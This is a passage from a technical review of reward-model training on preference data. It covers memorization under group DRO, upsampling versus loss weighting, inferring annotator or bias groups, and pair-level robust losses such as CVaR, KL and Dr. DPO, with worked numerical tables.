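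The model generalized well to pairs in which the chosen response was longer or more complex, but had to memorize many pairs in which it was shorter or simpler, as well as refusals. Group DRO is often meant to protect these bias-conflicting pairs, and memorization would make their training losses misleadingly low. In Community Alignment, memorization was also high for annotators with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom came from a second round of recruitment. Bias was not the only factor, since the model also memorized pairs that annotators found easy, where one response was much better than the other.

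These measurements come from models trained for three epochs, so they don't establish how much memorization affects the first epoch. Some responses were repeated even within the first epoch, because annotators in Community Alignment marked only the best of four responses, so each turn gave three pairs with the same chosen response.

Studies of text memorization suggest that larger models memorize more. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of test documents after as many as six passes, while 70-billion-parameter models memorized about 5% after one pass and 47 to 67% after six. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found that memorization rose sharply in the first few epochs of fine-tuning, often well before validation performance peaked. Both studies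 measured whether models could reproduce text. Remembering which of two responses was preferred takes far less information, so these rates may understate the risk for reward models.

### Upsampling turns one epoch into many

A run can last one epoch overall and still repeat a small group many times. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 belong to the smallest of three groups. If the sampler draws each group equally often, this group supplies a third of the 100,000 draws, and each of its pairs appears about 33 times. If those pairs come from rankings of four responses, each response is in three pairs and appears about 100 times. Meanwhile, about half of the other 99,000 pairs never appear, assuming the sampler draws with replacement.

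About 97% of the small group's recorded losses now come from pairs the model has already trained on, so the argument for a single pass no longer applies to the group that most needs protection. If the model memorizes those pairs, group DRO reduces the group's weight too soon.

Loss weighting avoids the repeats but makes the gradient noisier. The sampler draws every pair once, and the small group's loss is multiplied by 33. A batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no pairs from the small group. If it contains one, that pair carries 44% of the batch's total weight. Clipping large gradients, a common safeguard, would shrink the gradients from many of the batches that contain such pairs and give the group less influence than intended.

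Developers can also combine the two methods. Let $q_g$ be a group's intended share of the total weight and $s_g$ its share of the draws. Each loss then needs a factor of $q_g/s_g$. If gradients from all pairs have the same typical size, the mean squared size of a single weighted gradient is proportional to

$$\sum_g \frac{q_g^2}{s_g}$$

The table applies this to the example, treating the other two groups as one for simplicity. The small group always has a third of the total weight.

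| Small group's share of draws | Visits to each of its pairs | Factor on its loss | Mean squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 33.3 | 11.6 |
| 2% | 2 | 16.7 | 6.0 |
| 4% | 4 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 33.3% | 33 | 1 | 1.0 |

Most of the noise reduction comes from the first few repeats. Going from one visit to four cuts the mean squared gradient by 72%, and going from 10 to 33 reduces it little further.

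*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same tradeoff in machine translation. In one experiment, where about 1% of the data was Romanian and the rest Czech, the variance of the gradient norm between batches was 2.25 with loss weighting and 0.62 with upsampling. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives a similar explanation for why upsampling is more stable in classification. But when Li and colleagues paired Romanian with French and upsampled Romanian from 1.5% of the training examples drawn to about 30%, the model overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French.

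They solved this by upsampling heavily in the first half of training and then returning to the natural proportions. In a test with eight languages, this matched constant upsampling on the languages with less data and improved translation into the others by 1.5 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A reward model could follow a similar schedule without changing its objective by raising the small group's loss factor as its sampling share falls.

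### The nearest tests on preference data

Some studies come close to testing this directly. Ramesh and colleagues improved performance on the worst group with GR-IPO, but they trained a policy with an implicit reward and compared losses rather than training lengths. Mandal and colleagues trained explicit reward models for two epochs, but their robust loss was defined over individual pairs rather than groups.

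In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained explicit reward models that take a user's history into account. Their baselines include a reweighted loss but not group DRO. On DSP, a dataset of preference styles, reweighting reached 72.7% accuracy for minority styles and 76.4% for the majority. Another personalized method without reweighting reached 69.7% and 78.4%. One would expect this pattern if weights still had an effect, though the methods may have differed in other ways.

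Group DRO probably needs no extra regularization as long as the pairs and responses in each step have not appeared in earlier steps. Once the sampler repeats examples from a small group many times, the classifier results become a better guide, and some protection against memorization is probably necessary.

### A diagnostic protocol

Developers can check this on their own data in six steps:

1. Split the data by prompt, so that no held-out response appears in training. If the groups are populations of annotators, split by annotator too.
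2. Record each pair's loss before the update, along with how often the run has already used that pair and its responses.
3. At regular intervals, compute each group's mean loss on first visits, on repeat visits and on held-out pairs. Compare the three at the same point in training, since losses from early in the run come from a model that has learned little.
4. Train for three epochs at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and save a checkpoint after each epoch. One run then covers three training lengths.
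5. Compare average-loss training, fixed balanced weights and group DRO. Run the two weighted methods once with the small group at its natural share of the draws and once with that share raised to a third. Adjust the loss factors so that only the amount of repetition changes. This makes five configurations.
6. Repeat average-loss training and both versions of group DRO with stronger regularization. Fodeh and colleagues found weight decay between about 0.05 and 0.15 useful in their own task, so that range is a reasonable start.

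The full protocol takes 40 runs (five seeds for each of the eight configurations), so it makes sense to try it first on a small model. The table shows the most informative patterns.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The three losses stay close in every group, and group DRO has the best held-out worst group after one epoch | The failure doesn't occur | Train for one epoch without extra regularization |
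| First-visit loss is below held-out loss | The model has already seen the prompts or responses | Keep each prompt's comparisons in one batch |
| Repeat-visit loss falls far below held-out loss, but only with upsampling | Upsampling causes memorization | Limit the visits and weight the loss instead |
| By the third epoch, training losses are near zero and all methods have similar held-out results | The failure occurs as it does in classifiers | Stop earlier or regularize |
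| After one epoch at natural shares, weight decay widens group DRO's lead | One pass is not enough protection | Keep the regularization |
| The three losses stay close, but group DRO does no better than average-loss training | Memorization isn't the main problem | Check the noise floors, the group definitions and whether groups conflict |

Loss gaps are hard to measure in small groups. In the last fifth of the first epoch, the model sees about 200 of the group's 1,000 pairs for the first time. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.8 and 100 held-out pairs, the comparison can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.27 or more. Verhoeven and colleagues' design is more sensitive because it compares each pair's loss in runs that included it with its loss in runs that left it out. This design needs more training runs, but every pair in the group can contribute to the held-out estimate.

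## Finding groups when the labels are missing

Group DRO needs a group label for every preference pair, but many datasets don't have them. Developers can try to infer the groups, and the right method depends on what they are looking for. They can look for annotator types in the patterns across each person's choices, and for pairs that conflict with a bias among those that a model with the bias ranks wrongly. Sorting annotators into types won't reveal a length bias that all of them share, and collecting a model's errors won't show which annotators think alike.

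If developers already suspect a particular bias, such as length, a program can compute the groups directly. Developers need to infer the groups only for biases that nobody has identified.

### Sorting annotators into types

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a standard way to fit a mixture of hidden types. Suppose there are $K$ types, each with its own reward model $r_k$ and its own share $\eta_k$ of the annotators. The algorithm has five steps:

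1. Start with $K$ different reward models and a guess at the shares.
2. For each annotator, compute the probability of each type from all of that person's choices.
3. Refit each reward model on everyone's pairs, weighting each person's pairs by the probability that the person belongs to that type.
4. Set each type's share to its average probability over all annotators.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the probabilities settle.

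Let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that reward model $k$ gives to the choice annotator $i$ made in comparison $j$. Step 2 is then

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(i,j)}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P_l(i,j)}$$

The table works through this step for an annotator with three comparisons.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Current share of annotators | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the first choice | 0.40 | 0.80 |
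| Probability of the second choice | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the third choice | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.0504 | 0.1512 |
| Probability of the type | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In step 3, this annotator's pairs get a weight of 0.25 in the Bradley-Terry loss for type A and 0.75 in the loss for type B. If there were only two other annotators, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 for type A, then type A's share would fall from 0.70 to 0.60.

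The first choice alone would have raised the probability of type B only from 0.30 to 0.46, so the method needs several choices per person. Suppose the right reward model gives each choice 0.1 nats more log-probability, on average, than the wrong one. PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person would then multiply the odds of the right type by about 7, and Community Alignment's median of 67 would multiply them by about 800.

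*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) applies these steps to DPO. The method, EM-DPO, trains one policy per type and uses its log-probability ratios as the reward. Identical starting policies would get identical weights and never separate, so EM-DPO begins with a simple clustering of annotators. The result can still depend on this initial clustering. The derivation also assumes that the prompts people see are unrelated to their type, which is doubtful for PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts.

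The test of EM-DPO used 1,500 simulated annotators, each answering 32 questions from GlobalOpinionQA according to one country's survey results. The table shows preference accuracy in percent. Methods that train several policies have an advantage over a single model here, because each country's evaluation data was used to pick the policy that suited it best.

| Training | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
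|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Clusters of response embeddings | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| True country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO raised the lowest group accuracy by almost 3 points, but simple clustering also achieved most of that gain. Accuracy for Indonesia, the second-smallest group, was lower than with a single model.

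Storing a full model for every type takes a lot of memory. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reduces the memory needed by using the same kind of alternating steps, but with one small reward head per cluster on a shared, frozen encoder.

### One policy for users of unknown type

A deployed system may not know a new user's type, so Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one by minimizing the largest regret across types. A type's regret is the expected reward from its own best policy minus the expected reward from the shared policy. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change its regret, so Shirali and colleagues' objection to maximizing the lowest group reward doesn't apply to this method.

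Minimizing the regret directly would require new responses and scores from all $K$ policies at every step. A version that needs less computation repeats three steps. It gives each annotator a weight of $\sum_k w_k \gamma_{ik}$, where $w_k$ is the current weight of type $k$, trains the shared policy with weighted DPO for 250 batches, then measures each type's regret and shifts weight toward the types with the most regret. Another version only mixes the policies that EM-DPO has already trained, and finds the proportions by solving a small zero-sum game.

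On the survey data, the version that needs less computation had a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for one ordinary DPO model and 3.54 for an equal mix of the policies. On a second dataset, with simulated personalities, the corresponding figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These are regrets for the four types that the algorithm inferred, although the second dataset had only three real personalities. If EM had merged a small group into a larger one, the small group's regret would not appear in the results.

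### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, also fit a mixture of reward models, but they use no annotator identities and let the weights depend on the prompt:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big)$$

Each $r_k$ is a linear head on a frozen reward model with three billion parameters, and a small router network produces the weights $f_k(x)$. In a second stage, the router also takes a description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigor, as input and learns from 50 labelled examples per criterion. Heads with a lower loss on an example get more weight, the reverse of group DRO's update.

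The groups in these tests were rating criteria. On RPR, a dataset with nine criteria, average accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model and 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights. The lowest accuracy on any criterion rose from 33.3% to 62.9%, although accuracy on creativity fell by 5 points. The single model was at a disadvantage because the training labels came from different criteria and its input didn't identify which criterion applied. On HelpSteer2, average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 78.3% and the lowest accuracy from 66.9% to 71.4%.

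A prompt-dependent mixture can't distinguish two people who disagree about the same prompt unless its input also includes information about them. Variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024) instead represents each person by a vector. An encoder turns the person's comparisons into a probability distribution over such vectors, and the reward model takes a vector as an extra input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's reward from a few example comparisons in its input. Neither approach has to assume a fixed number of types, but developers would still have to cluster the people to use group DRO, which needs a finite list of groups.

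Some evidence suggests that flexible models help more as annotators become more varied. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested a reward model with several expert networks on simulated control tasks, keeping the number of pairs constant. That model's advantage over one with a single shared encoder was negligible with 10 annotators but substantial with 100.

### What single comparisons cannot reveal

If each person supplies only one comparison, very different populations can produce the same data. Suppose some people like a formal style and score a formal reply ln 9, a neutral one 0 and an informal one −ln 9, so they choose formal over neutral 90% of the time. Others have the opposite scores, and a third type is indifferent. The table compares two populations.

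| Evidence from each person | 60% prefer formal, 40% informal | 20% prefer formal, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison: chose formal over neutral | 58% | 58% |
| Two such comparisons: chose formal both times | 49% | 36% |
| One choice among all three: chose neutral | 10% | 29% |

The first row would be identical for any pair of responses, however much data developers collected. In general, if equal numbers of people have exactly opposite tastes, replacing them all with indifferent people doesn't change any of the pairwise probabilities. Chidambaram and colleagues prove the limit with the simplest case, in which half the users have tastes opposite to the other half's, so every comparison splits 50/50.

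Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a more hopeful result for a narrower problem in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. If there are exactly two Bradley-Terry types and at least five items, the pairwise probabilities determine both types' scores and shares for almost all parameter values. Exactly opposite tastes are among the exceptions. Four items are too few because they give only six pairs for seven unknowns, while five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns. The theorem assumes that developers know the exact probability for every pair of items, whereas a typical preference dataset has only two responses and one label per prompt.

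Several labels per person help because they show which choices go together, as in the table's second row, so datasets should keep annotator identifiers, even anonymous ones. Recovering each individual's reward takes much more data than recovering a few types. Chidambaram and colleagues show that recovering a person's linear reward takes at least as many suitably varied comparisons from that person as there are features.

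A single choice among three responses can also be enough. In the table's third row, a divided population rarely picks the neutral reply, while an indifferent one picks it often. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved the general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models. It says that such choices determine the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited data and four conditions:

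- Rewards are linear in known features.
- The features vary freely around zero.
- People's tastes are independent of the responses they see.
- The distribution of tastes doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

Reward models learn their features, so the first condition fails in practice. The theorem also doesn't specify how large a sample is needed. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that identification of the distribution function in this model is "necessarily irregular", so estimation errors can't shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. The share of people with a given preference is one value of that function, so estimating a group's size this way could take a lot of data.

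In a small test with three simulated personalities, two were exact opposites, and each user made one choice. When users chose between two options, EM-DPO's lowest accuracy was 51.5%, about the same as the 51.2% for one DPO model. With three options it was 58.4%, still far below the 71.0% from training with the true labels. Community Alignment already records choices among four responses, so developers can treat each one as a single four-way choice in the EM likelihood instead of splitting it into pairs.

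### Finding pairs that conflict with a bias

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary classifier for a limited time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a new model with those examples repeated several times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, along with the worst group's share of the training data and of the collected errors.

| Task | Average-loss training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of data | Share of errors |
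|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 1.2 | 19.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Toxic comments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 0.9 | 7.8 |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap to group DRO, even though most of the collected errors came from outside the worst group. It helped least on MultiNLI, where the errors were least concentrated in that group.

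For a reward model, the errors are pairs in which the rejected response scores higher. A model that has memorized its training pairs makes no such errors on them, so developers can train on half the data and score the other half, then swap. In the earlier example of 40,000 pairs, about 10,100 would be errors if the accuracies were the same as on new data. Only 288 of these would come from the 600 difficult safety pairs, so that group's share would rise from 1.5% of the data to 2.8% of the errors, which is close to the MultiNLI case.

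Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, freeze a reference model and split the data into two "environments" so that the labels that go with the same prediction differ as much as possible between them. They can then run group DRO with these environments as the groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups.

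With preference pairs, the search for groups can end up just collecting the reference model's errors. If the model's preferred response is listed first in every pair, the sharpest split among equally confident predictions separates pairs where the annotator agreed with the model from pairs where the annotator disagreed. For toxic comment classification, Creager and colleagues used a shortcut that produced this same division into correct and incorrect predictions, and worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

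Other methods cluster a model's internal features. For reward models, it makes sense to cluster the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features, since clusters of prompts mostly reflect topic. In the earlier notation, quality adds $u$ to this difference and length adds $v$ or $-v$. Bias-conflicting pairs lie near $u-v$, while mislabelled pairs that would fit the bias if labelled correctly lie near $-u-v$. Both kinds of pair produce a high loss, but their features can distinguish them if the quality direction is clear enough.

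*ProME* avoids very small groups by splitting examples at the median margin. For a reward model, the margin would be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Wang and colleagues use a checkpoint of the model they are training to make the split, because a separate reference model may have different weaknesses.

### Inferring groups during policy training

The group invariant method of Zheng and colleagues infers groups while the policy is training. It adds a small classifier to the last layer of the critic, a network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. The classifier gives each response a probability of belonging to each of two groups, and training alternates between two objectives:

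1. Adjust the classifier to maximize the variance between the groups' average returns. With two groups, this means making the performance gap as large as possible.
2. Adjust the policy to increase the average return while reducing the same variance.

The groups can change as the policy changes. The method also multiplies the KL penalty by a response's probability of belonging to the better-performing group, so the policy can move further from the reference model on difficult material.

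This method groups the policy's own responses rather than preference pairs. To adapt it to reward model training, developers could replace the return with the Bradley-Terry loss. The classifier should see the prompt and both responses in random order, but not the label. If it saw the label, it could simply separate pairs where the reward model agrees with the label from pairs where it disagrees. Without the label, it can use only patterns in the text, and random labelling mistakes don't follow any. It could still pick out a group of near-ties, which have a high noise floor, so the gap between groups should be measured in excess loss (the loss above that floor).

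### Rare or mislabelled?

The main objection to error-based groups is that a high loss may only mean a wrong label. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the same response in every pair, and the first model ranks all of these majority choices correctly. Its "errors" are then the other 25% of labels. Including each of them three times in the second round would produce ties, and including them more often would train the new model to rank the minority's choices higher. Group DRO on the correct and incorrect groups would also produce ties.

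How well a reference model's errors identify groups depends partly on what that model has learned. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in a digit-recognition task where color was a misleading cue. With 25% of labels wrong, color predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the reference model relied on color and its errors revealed the bias. The final model reached 68.4% accuracy when the link between color and label was reversed, close to the maximum of 75%. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, the reference model learned shape and the method failed. A reference model built to use only color worked at every noise level. For preference pairs, developers could train a similarly biased reward model by withholding the prompt, since the model would then have to rely mainly on style.

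Collecting more labels per pair also helps. Suppose the first model agrees with the majority on 85% of pairs, and each label independently departs from the majority 20% of the time. Then 29% of labels contradict the model, and in 59% of those cases the label is what departs from the majority. If developers ask a second annotator about these pairs and keep only those where the new label also contradicts the model, that share falls to 26%. A third label reduces it to 8%, but by then the process has discarded 36% of the real model errors that the first label caught. The new annotators should come from the same population as the original one. Otherwise this filter would remove a minority's real preferences, which *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues are a signal to learn from.

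A small validation set with group labels makes a large difference, though someone still has to know which groups to label. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, 119 validation examples worked as well as the full set, but using half that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

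Developers can also check whether the collected errors share an attribute, but random labelling mistakes can produce misleading patterns. If the better response is longer in 60% of pairs and 20% of labels are wrong at random, the shorter response is marked as chosen in 60% of the mislabelled pairs but only 44% of all pairs. The errors would then suggest a length bias even if the model had none. Attributes that don't depend on the label, such as the topic or the absolute difference in length, avoid this problem.

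Liu and colleagues also tested whether the particular errors mattered by replacing each one with a random example from the same group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit therefore came from giving more weight to the right groups, not from the hardest or mislabelled examples within them.

### Checking inferred groups before training on them

In some cases no amount of data can settle which feature is the bias. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves this for a graph-classification problem in which two different sets of environments mix into identical training data. Any algorithm must fail on one of them. Inferred groups are therefore hypotheses, and developers can test them in six steps:

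1. Repeat the inference with several seeds. The numbering of the groups may change, but the same people or pairs should mostly stay together.
2. For annotator types, infer each person's type from some of their comparisons and measure the loss on the rest. Compare this with a single reward model, and with types inferred after shuffling the annotator identifiers. If shuffling makes no difference, the types don't describe people.
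3. For bias groups, label a few hundred pairs by hand. Measure what share of the known bias-conflicting pairs the method found, and how much more common they are in the inferred group than in the full data.
4. Collect extra labels for a sample from each group and estimate its noise floor, so that the group weights can depend on excess loss.
5. Read examples from each group and describe what they have in common. Shen and colleagues suggest testing each reward head on safety data and disabling any that gives unusually high scores to the rejected responses, since a mixture can learn harmful preferences as easily as useful ones.
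6. Fix the groups, then compare group DRO on them with group DRO on random groups of the same sizes. Score both on separately labelled groups, because a method can equalize its own inferred groups without helping any real one.

Keeping the groups fixed matters because the model's errors change as it trains. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% when they recomputed the errors every 10 epochs, 72.1% when they did so every 20, and 88.6% when they waited 50.

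EM separates annotators by differences in their preferences, so the types it finds will often conflict. As with any conflicting groups, developers must then choose between conditioning on the type, training separate reward models, and accepting indifference.

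## Robust losses over individual pairs, without groups

Group-free DRO weights individual preference pairs rather than groups. It starts with equal weights and shifts them, within a limit, toward the pairs with the highest loss. Because those pairs are often mislabelled, some losses also called "robust" instead shift weight toward pairs the model already ranks correctly.

### How far the weights can move

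Suppose a batch has $n$ pairs with losses $\ell_i$ and weights $q_i$, which are non-negative and sum to one. Each of these sets limits the weights differently:

- **Total variation** requires $\frac12\sum_i |q_i - \frac1n| \le \rho$. The worst case takes a share $\rho$ of the weight from the easiest pairs and gives it to the hardest one.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at level $\alpha$ requires $q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$. The worst case is the mean loss over the hardest share $\alpha$ of the pairs.
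- **Chi-squared** requires $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (nq_i-1)^2 \le \rho$. Weights rise in a straight line with the loss. Until the easiest pair's weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss is the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations.
- **KL** requires $\sum_i q_i \ln(nq_i) \le \rho$. The worst-case weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, and a larger radius $\rho$ means a smaller $\tau$.

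The table applies them to a batch with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.3. The chi-squared and KL radii give about the same worst-case loss as a total variation radius of 0.25.

| Set | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 0.7 | Weight on 2.3 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Total variation, $\rho = 0.25$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
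| Chi-squared, $\rho = 0.2$ | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| KL, $\rho = 0.18$ ($\tau = 1.6$) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A Wasserstein set instead lets the pairs themselves move, with a penalty that depends on how far they move, so it can cover prompts and responses that are close to the training data but not in it. Someone has to choose how to measure distance, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chosen measure may not match what people consider similar.

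### Training reward models on the hardest pairs

Mandal and colleagues train reward models with a total variation set. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of pairs and compute their Bradley-Terry losses.
2. Find the weights within the radius that give the highest weighted loss. The researchers use a general-purpose solver, but sorting the losses gives the same answer.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, treating the weights as constants.

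They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with low-rank adapters for two epochs on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which combines several preference datasets. They tested it on the original RewardBench, which has 23 subsets in four categories. The table gives accuracies in percent, and a radius of zero means ordinary training. The last two columns are for models trained without one of the data sources, either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH) or the Chatbot Arena conversations.

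| Radius | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Math subset of Reasoning | Average | Average without HH | Average without Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.6 | 65.2 | 47.7 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| 0.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 55.5 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| 0.2 | 44.5 | 72.7 | 61.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| 0.4 | 45.0 | 76.3 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 71.8 | 69.2 |
| 0.6 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 51.8 |
| 0.8 | 44.7 | 74.5 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 |
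| 1.0 | 41.7 | 76.6 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 66.7 | 61.9 |

A radius of 0.4 raised the average by 2.9 points, almost entirely because of the math subset. Mean accuracy on the six other reasoning subsets, which test code, fell from 82.8% to 82.1%. Chat-Hard was the weakest category under ordinary training, and no radius improved it, so worst-category accuracy did not rise.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Mandal and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars. Math accuracy falls from 71.1% to 55.3% as the radius increases from 0.4 to 0.6, then rises back to 70.9%. Their appendix lists two ordinary models trained without the HH data, apparently with the same settings. These averaged 73.6% and 73.0% on RewardBench and differed by 2.2 points on another benchmark, so random variation between runs could explain some of the smaller gains.

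The researchers call 0.4 the optimal radius based on the RewardBench scores themselves. If they had used held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback to choose it, they would have picked 0.1, where the RewardBench average is only 1.1 points above ordinary training. When they removed either data source, a radius of 0.4 did worse than ordinary training. Their chi-squared runs, all without the HH data, scored 74.5% at a radius of 0.2, up from 73.0%, but only 56.5% at 0.4. The same doubts apply to their policy experiments, which build on these reward models.

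### What a large radius does to a batch

Mandal and colleagues list a batch size of 16 pairs per device. If each device computes its own weights, a radius of 0.4 gives the hardest pair 46% of the total weight and the six easiest none. A radius of 1.0 gives the hardest pair all the weight, so the model learns from only one of the 16 pairs. The same radius has a much stronger effect in a larger batch. In a batch of 64, a radius of 0.4 would give the hardest pair 42% of the weight, which is 27 times an equal share, compared with about 7 times in a batch of 16.

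This concentration also causes a problem for the convergence proof. For losses between 0 and $B$, the proof bounds the gap between the true worst-case loss and its average over batches by

$$3B(1+2\rho)\sqrt{\frac{4+\ln n}{n}}$$

Suppose one pair in a million has a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0. With a radius of 0.4, the true worst-case loss is 0.4, because 40% of the weight can move to the rare pair. But a batch of 10,000 contains such a pair only 1% of the time, so the worst-case loss computed on each batch averages about 0.004. The gap is about 0.4, which exceeds the bound of 0.2.

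CVaR and chi-squared sets don't have this problem, because they limit how much weight a very rare pair can get. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the gap shrinks for both as batch size grows. In their image-classification tests, the gap was negligible with batches as small as 10.

### Why hard pairs may be noise

If 25% of labels go against the majority, 99% of batches of 16 contain at least one such label. Once the model has learned the majority preference, the hardest pair in a batch will usually be one with such a label. Giving that pair more weight makes the model less confident in correct rankings.

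If annotators split 75/25 on every pair, average-loss training predicts the majority's choice with probability 0.75. A total variation set of radius $\rho$ can raise the share of minority labels from 0.25 to $0.25+\rho$, so the robust model's prediction falls to $0.75-\rho$, with a minimum of 0.5. At a radius of 0.1, the score difference between the two responses falls from 1.10 to 0.62, and at 0.25 or more they tie. CVaR also produces ties at any level of 0.5 or below. Real datasets also contain pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, which would keep a trained model from scoring all responses equally.

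Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested in *DORO* whether noise caused DRO's poor performance in practice. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, both CVaR and chi-squared training had lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. They then removed the examples with the highest losses under ordinary training, about a fifth of the 5,049 training examples, and both robust methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, the robust methods got worse again, but ordinary training barely got worse.

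Their remedy is to discard a fixed share of the highest losses in each batch before computing the robust weights. In the batch of four, discarding the top quarter removes the pair with a loss of 2.3, so its weight falls from 0.50 to zero. The pair with a loss of 0.7 is now the hardest, and a total variation radius of 0.25 gives it a weight of 0.58. The method improved performance and stability on tabular, image and text classification. But *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean. In preference data, the filter could also discard correctly labelled pairs that conflict with a bias, because these can also have the highest losses.

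A small radius is less risky. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains on rankings of four responses, used a radius of 0.05 on clean labels. A small Qwen model trained this way averaged 62.6% on RewardBench, compared with 61.1% for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Training on rankings instead of pairs may explain some of that difference.

### Two KL methods that pull in opposite directions

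Two published versions of DPO both use a KL set around the training pairs. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, take the worst case over the set, so their KLDPO gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$$

Harder pairs get more weight. Dr. DPO, the method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, instead minimizes

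$$-\beta' \ln \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\ell/\beta')\big]$$

Differentiating this gives each pair a weight proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/\beta')$, so pairs with higher loss get less weight. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same weights and notes that they increase with the model's current probability of the labelled preference.

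The reversal comes from a sign in Dr. DPO's derivation, which picks the distribution that maximizes the log-likelihood. Because the log-likelihood is the negative of the loss, this is the most favorable distribution in the set, although the paper calls it the worst case. In the paper's example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the second because of a flipped label. With $\beta' = 0.1$, their weights are about 2.0 and 0.0, and the summed loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2.

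Ignoring suspicious pairs is a reasonable response to random labelling errors. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on the HH data with different shares of the labels flipped, then measured its preference accuracy.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

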